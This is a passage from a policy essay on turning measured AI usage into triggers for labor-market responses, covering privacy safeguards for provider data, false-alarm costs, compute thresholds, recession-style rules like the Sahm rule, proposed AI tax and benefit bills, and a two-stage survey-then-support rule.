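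The strongest protection is for the government never to receive conversations. Providers would sort the conversations themselves and send only counts, and a statistical agency would hold the counts under a law that bans their use for policing, immigration, tax or decisions about a particular firm. CIPSEA's rule that agencies use protected data only for statistics is a good model. The law should also fix the list of questions and require public notice before anyone changes it, since one new question could turn a labor statistic into a political one. The agency should also avoid fine geographic detail. Clio did not support analysis by location when Anthropic introduced it, but the Workforce Transparency Act calls for figures by state or metropolitan area.

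Technology can enforce some of these limits. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system in which people's devices encrypt their data and specify which processing steps the server may carry out. A model then classifies the data inside sealed hardware, which releases only totals with random noise added. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical design. Google has published the code so that outsiders can check it, and has used the system to study its Recorder app. According to Google's description of Private AI Compute, the company also runs some AI requests on sealed machines that its own administrators can't access. If a provider handled all its traffic that way, it could count tasks only by building a counter into the sealed system in advance.

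These privacy protections would not work for warnings about dangerous capabilities, because investigators have to identify the account behind an attack. A government that wants both kinds of warning should give each its own staff, databases and legal powers. If police could search the labor statistics for suspects, companies and their employees would have good reason to keep their AI use out of the data.

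## Using the signal to trigger government action

The sixth premise is that the government can respond sensibly to the warning. Suppose statisticians tell the labor ministry that firms employing many claims handlers have begun settling claims without human review. The ministry could send insurers a questionnaire, extend unemployment benefits or ask for limits on automated settlements. If the claims handlers then kept their jobs, the questionnaire would have wasted a little time, while the limits could have cost insurers and their customers billions.

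Brookings suggests that when AI is heavily used for marketing and writing, local workforce boards could teach content creators to use AI tools or to move into tasks that AI can't do. It does not specify how much use would trigger this response, or how long that use would have to last.

### What counts as a trigger

A trigger is a measured condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a specified action. For example, a law might extend claims handlers' unemployment benefits by 13 weeks if insurers' hiring of them stays 15 percent below the previous year's level for two quarters. A forecast that put the chance of such a fall at 40 percent, or a dashboard that showed the hiring figures every month, would not require anyone to act. A permanent rule, such as a 2 percent tax on all tokens sold, would apply regardless of the hiring figures.

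A trigger also needs a named source of data, someone responsible for acting, and a condition for stopping. If the extra benefits started at a 15 percent fall in hiring and stopped when the fall shrank to 14 percent, small changes in the data could repeatedly switch them on and off. A lower threshold for stopping, such as 5 percent, would prevent this.

### What a false alarm would cost

The table gives invented costs for acting on a false alarm about an occupation with 300,000 claims handlers.

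| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | How I get the figure |
|---|---|---|
| A closer look at existing data | $30,000 | Two analysts for a month |
| A compulsory survey | $2 million | Three hours' work at each of 5,000 insurers, plus the agency's costs |
| An audit of AI records | $4 million | 20 insurers at $200,000 each |
| Longer unemployment benefits | $78 million | 6,000 people who would have been out of work anyway, at $500 a week for 26 weeks |
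| A six-month limit on automated settlements | $2 billion | Half of the $4 billion a year that insurers save with AI |

The costs depend heavily on how the policy is designed. Longer unemployment benefits are fairly cheap in a false alarm because they go only to people who have lost their jobs and used up their ordinary benefits. Paying the same $13,000 to all 300,000 claims handlers would cost $3.9 billion, fifty times as much.

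A government can compare these costs with the chance that an alarm is real. If acting on a real alarm brings a net benefit of *B* and acting on a false one costs *C*, the action is worthwhile on average when the chance exceeds

*C* / (*B* + *C*).

If the survey would bring $20 million of value when the alarm is real, it is worth doing when the alarm has more than a 9 percent chance of being real. The minimum is about 21 percent for paying benefits for longer, if that would be worth $300 million, and 40 percent for limiting automated settlements, if that would be worth $3 billion. An alarm with a one-in-six chance of being real would therefore justify only the survey. These percentages are illustrative, because the value of each action is much harder to estimate than its cost.

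Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts responses into four groups: "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence the choices of employers and workers, "buffers" that reduce the harm from lost work, and "shifts" that change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth AI creates. Buffers are best suited to a trigger because people need them only when they lose work. Shifts could take too many years to set up after an alarm. Brakes can work quickly, but using them after a false alarm would be expensive.

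For dangerous capabilities, action can come before a survey. Suspending one suspicious account for a day does little harm, while waiting for survey results could give a cyberattack time to finish.

### Why training-compute thresholds are losing force

The best-known triggers in AI law are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Ord (2025) gives the main examples in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. Parts of the EU's AI Act apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶, as did an executive order by President Biden that has since been rescinded. These thresholds let regulators focus on a few powerful models and exempt the rest.

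Training-compute thresholds work only if training compute is a good guide to what a model can do. It is becoming a worse guide because models can often do better on hard problems by using more inference. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference as usual and performs like one trained with 10²⁷. That model is well below both thresholds, even though it performs like one above them.

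The size of this effect is uncertain. Ord cites research suggesting that ten times as much inference can help as much as 3 to 10 times as much training. A 10,000-fold increase in inference is four tenfold steps, so it would be equivalent to between 81 (3⁴) and 10,000 (10⁴) times as much training. At the low end, the model in Ord's example would perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below California's. The gains also tend to level off after a few tenfold steps, although developers keep finding ways to raise the point at which this happens.

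Using 10,000 times as much inference on every request would be very expensive, but someone with a single important task could afford it. If an ordinary answer takes 2,000 tokens, an answer with 10,000 times as much inference takes 20 million, which costs about $17 at DeepSeek V4 Pro's price of 87 cents per million output tokens. Ord therefore expects inference scaling to make open-weight models somewhat less important overall, but warns that it could increase misuse by people who need high performance on only a few tasks, such as getting information about chemical or biological weapons.

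Ord would still keep the thresholds, since the most capable models will probably continue to use a lot of training compute and can benefit from extra inference too. Regulators could add a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to reason at length. This would cover more of the risky models but make the rule more complicated. Regulators could also test what models can do when given a lot of inference compute. The EU can already classify a model as risky based on its capabilities, but California would have to change its law.

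Tokens per job would be a better guide to how intensively someone is using a model than its total inference, which mostly measures popularity. A small model answering a billion simple questions could exceed a threshold on total inference that a stronger model working on a few dangerous problems would not reach. Ordinary agents also use millions of tokens on long jobs, so a high count per job should lead only to a test of the model's abilities.

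### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company either observes or expects a large enough speedup. On November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

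Waiting for observations could have been harmful. If AI is progressing at twice its previous pace, it makes a year's worth of progress at the old pace during six months of data collection. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before had come out only five days earlier, and the speedup it describes had already happened.

However, outsiders can't check an expectation the way they can check a count of tokens or completed tasks. A company that wanted to avoid the threshold could keep predicting slower progress. A law that used expectations would probably need an independent evaluator with access to the company's internal records to make the forecast. Usage data could then contribute to the forecast without triggering action by itself.

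### Lessons from recession rules

Unemployment triggers have a much longer record. The best-known is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm, which signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest point in the previous 12 months. It has signaled each of the eight US recessions since 1970, usually within a few months of its start.

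The Sahm rule also gave a false alarm in July 2024. The average of the latest three monthly unemployment rates (4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent) was 4.13 percent, 0.53 points above the previous low of 3.6 percent, but no recession followed. Sahm had cautioned that the rule might be misleading that summer, because part of the increase came from more people looking for work, including immigrants. An AI trigger could also be set off by causes other than the one it was meant to detect, and it would not have eight past events on which to test its threshold.

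A 2025 proposal would build the same test into unemployment insurance. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Bennet (2025), the proposal would offer 13 more weeks of benefits when the national unemployment rate rose by 0.5 points in this way, or when the state or national average reached 5.5 percent. If this had been law in 2024, the false alarm would have extended benefits nationwide, but only for people still out of work when their regular benefits ended.

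Other senators have suggested unemployment triggers with AI in mind. Kumaresan's *AI Tax Coming?* (2026) reports that Brian Schatz planned a bill that would set off an "automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters. In October, Ron Wyden introduced a bill that would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026).

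National triggers like these would miss rapid automation in a single occupation. The US labor force is about 170 million people, so a 0.5-point rise in the unemployment rate means 850,000 more people out of work. If all 300,000 claims handlers lost their jobs and found no others, the rate would rise by less than 0.2 points.

They would also miss many of the people AI affects first. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* argues that hiring and labor force participation may be better measures, because people who can't find a first job may never enter the workforce and so don't count as unemployed. Benefit claims are an even worse measure. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that claims did not rise along with unemployment in 2026, and that researchers blame differences in state rules.

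### Proposals that link policy to AI

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) comes closest to combining measured AI use with a trigger. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it on August 6, 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Large AI companies would pay a tax on either the value of their tokens or their revenue from AI, whichever came to more. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the rates would be 2 percent on tokens and 3 percent on revenue at unemployment of 5 percent or less. The rates would rise with unemployment, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

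The two tax bases make avoidance harder. If a company charged $20 for a subscription that included tokens worth $50, it would owe 60 cents on the revenue but $1 on the tokens. The token tax is larger whenever the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the revenue, so a company could not avoid the tax by selling AI cheaply and making its money elsewhere. But someone would have to decide what the tokens were worth, and list prices can fall by 80 percent in a few weeks.

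The program would be small at the starting rates. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was running at $68 billion a year. If all of it were taxable, a 3 percent tax would raise about $2 billion a year, enough to pay for 34,000 jobs at $60,000 each.

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, proposed an "AI dividend" while running for Congress. It would fund direct payments to Americans and retraining, partly through a token tax, according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Payments would begin after a sustained fall in labor force participation, a squeeze on wages in affected sectors, or rapid AI-driven productivity growth without matching job growth. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores wants these conditions, "not political discretion," to determine when payments start, but he gives no threshold for any of them.

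OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) also proposes a trigger. Cash, training and wage insurance would expand automatically when disruption from AI exceeded "defined thresholds," according to OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The summary does not name the measure or the thresholds, and OpenAI describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory," so a government would have to design the trigger before putting it into law.

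Searchlight's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* criticizes the part of OpenAI's plan that deals with displacement in particular industries, comparing it to Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct US program with restrictive eligibility rules. It recommends that Congress expand programs for all unemployed workers. A laid-off claims handler, for example, may not be able to prove that they lost their job to AI. An AI trigger could avoid this problem by starting support across a sector, so that everyone who then loses a job there is covered.

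Anthropic (2026) uses unemployment as the main trigger in its Economic Policy Framework:

| Unemployment | Main responses Anthropic suggests |
|---|---|
| About 5% | Capital accounts that give people a stake in AI's gains, wage insurance and training grants |
| About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, support for workers in hard-hit industries, and rules to manage the pace of displacement |
| Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, possibly paid for in part by levies on AI use |

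Anthropic also wants AI companies to report how customers use their models, and wants a government unit to watch each sector for early signs of disruption. It does not specify how much AI use should prompt a response. These proposals mention token counts mainly as something to tax, and none would start support for workers in response to a rise in measured AI use.

### A two-stage rule

AI use could still have a role if it decided only when a government should look more closely. Suppose a law sets two conditions for each sector:

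1. **Survey.** If quality-adjusted AI use has quadrupled in a year, and more than half of runs have been unsupervised in each of the last two quarters, the statistical agency must send the sector's firms a compulsory survey within 60 days.
2. **Support.** If payroll records then show that hiring in the affected occupations has fallen at least 15 percent relative to similar occupations elsewhere, unemployment benefits last longer for everyone in the sector who loses a job.

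A run is one job that an AI system does from instruction to result, and it is unsupervised if no person steps in along the way.

The term "quality-adjusted" needs a careful definition. Korinek and McKelvey's index of AI output grew about 24-fold a year, so nearly every sector would pass a fourfold threshold under their adjustment. Raw token counts would be little better, since traffic on Google's APIs grew more than fourfold in about a year. A more useful measure would weight each run by how long a person would take to do the same work, as Anthropic does when it estimates Claude's share of its research, and would keep those weights fixed.

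Here is how the rule would work in three invented cases, all in insurance.

| Case | AI use compared with a year earlier | Unsupervised runs | Survey? | Relative change in hiring | Longer benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price cut | 1.5 times | 35% | No | None | No |
| Wave of automation | 5 times | 63% | Yes | −18% | Yes |
| Large insurer changes provider | 4.5 times | 60% | Yes | None | No |

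In the first case, a provider cuts its prices by 80 percent. Insurers let their models reason for longer, and token use rises tenfold. The number of AI runs rises by only half, so the agency does not act. A trigger based on tokens would have given a false alarm. If insurers instead used the cheaper tokens to have AI check every claim four times, runs could quadruple and the agency might send a survey. It would find that the number of claims and the number of employees had not changed.

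In the second case, insurers stop hiring claims handlers in April and begin layoffs in September. The first condition is met at the end of June, and providers report their figures by July 31. The agency sends the survey by September 29 and gives firms 30 days to answer. By then payroll records show the fall in hiring, and longer benefits become available on December 1.

That is three months after the first layoffs, but it may be soon enough. Regular benefits last 26 weeks in most states, so people laid off in September would not need the extension until March. The rule would do much less for graduates who had been looking for a first job since April, because they usually don't qualify for unemployment benefits. They would need a different kind of support, such as subsidized training places.

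In the third case, a large insurer stops running an open-weight model on its own machines and moves the work to a commercial provider. The sector's recorded use jumps from 1 million to 4.5 million hours' worth of work a quarter. The survey covers use on firms' own machines in both years and shows no real increase. The agency could have suspected this sooner by recalculating the growth rate without the largest customer. But it should not cancel the survey just because the growth disappears in that calculation, since one large insurer might really be automating its claims work.

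The payroll condition is also needed because firms that use AI heavily may be growing. Windfall Trust describes a study by Ramp and Revelio Labs in which the heaviest adopters increased their headcount by 10 to 12 percent compared with similar firms that adopted AI more slowly. Two Harvard researchers replied that growing firms might be spending more on AI along with everything else. In either case, paying for worker support whenever AI use rose would send much of the money to the wrong places.

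The rule has a serious gap because an insurer that simply stopped checking its model's decisions, like the claims office in the earlier example, would not meet the first condition. A sharp fall in hiring should therefore be enough to start a survey, even if AI use is flat.

### How firms could get around it

A firm could keep its numbers low by dividing its work among several accounts or providers, moving it to an open-weight model, or having an employee click "approve" on 300 claims an hour so that the runs count as supervised. Splitting one ten-hour job into ten one-hour jobs would not help, because the weights would add up to the same total. Dividing work among providers would not help if all the providers reported and the agency could match the accounts to the firm. A survey question about how long employees spend on each claim could reveal the empty approvals, since 300 claims an hour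 leaves 12 seconds for each.

Use of open-weight models is harder to tax. H.R. 10044 would tax a company that uses one to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). The company could reply that it had bought AI to serve more customers, and a tax inspector would have to judge its motives. The company's answer to a survey question about its AI chips would be easier to check than its motives.

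A firm's incentive to misreport its inference compute depends on what the government does with the data. One firm in a sector of 5,000 has little reason to hide its use to avoid a survey, because its own figures would barely change the sector's total. It has a much stronger reason if its tax bill depends on those figures. This is an argument for not basing taxes or deployment limits on the usage data that a warning relies on.

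Some states and companies might also want to set off the trigger. A state could gain federal money for its unemployed residents, and an insurer planning layoffs might want the public to pay for part of the consequences. Payroll records are harder to exaggerate than AI use, because firms pay taxes on the wages they report.

### Acting on judgment instead

Any threshold for AI use would be partly a guess, and a threshold that is right for 2027 may be wrong a year later if AI gets much cheaper. Officials can also use evidence that lawmakers didn't anticipate, such as a regulator's decision to allow automated settlements or a union's report that insurers have stopped checking claims.

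The history of unemployment insurance supports both automatic rules and case-by-case judgment. Anthropic notes that the triggers for extended benefits can act late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. This favors judgment, because legislators noticed a need that the formula had not covered. But the unemployed then depended on Congress agreeing in time, and an automatic rule should prevent that kind of delay.

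Some measures should not wait for the signal. Anthropic's proposed capital accounts would have to start before disruption is visible, because investments need years to grow. Weinberg similarly argues in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now* for raising money early and deciding later how to help displaced workers. A Carnegie Endowment paper recommends policies that work in a wide range of scenarios, including better data collection and trials of wage insurance. The trials would show whether wage insurance works before a government has to offer it to hundreds of thousands of people.

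For the rest, it is probably best to make cheap responses automatic and leave expensive ones to officials. The survey would go out whenever its condition was met, so nobody could delay it because the results might be embarrassing. Longer benefits could also be automatic once payroll records agreed, because they would cost fairly little in a false alarm. A minister or regulator would decide whether to limit deployment, and would have 30 days after the survey to act or publish reasons for not acting. The same official could start support early if insurers announced large layoffs before the payroll figures were ready.
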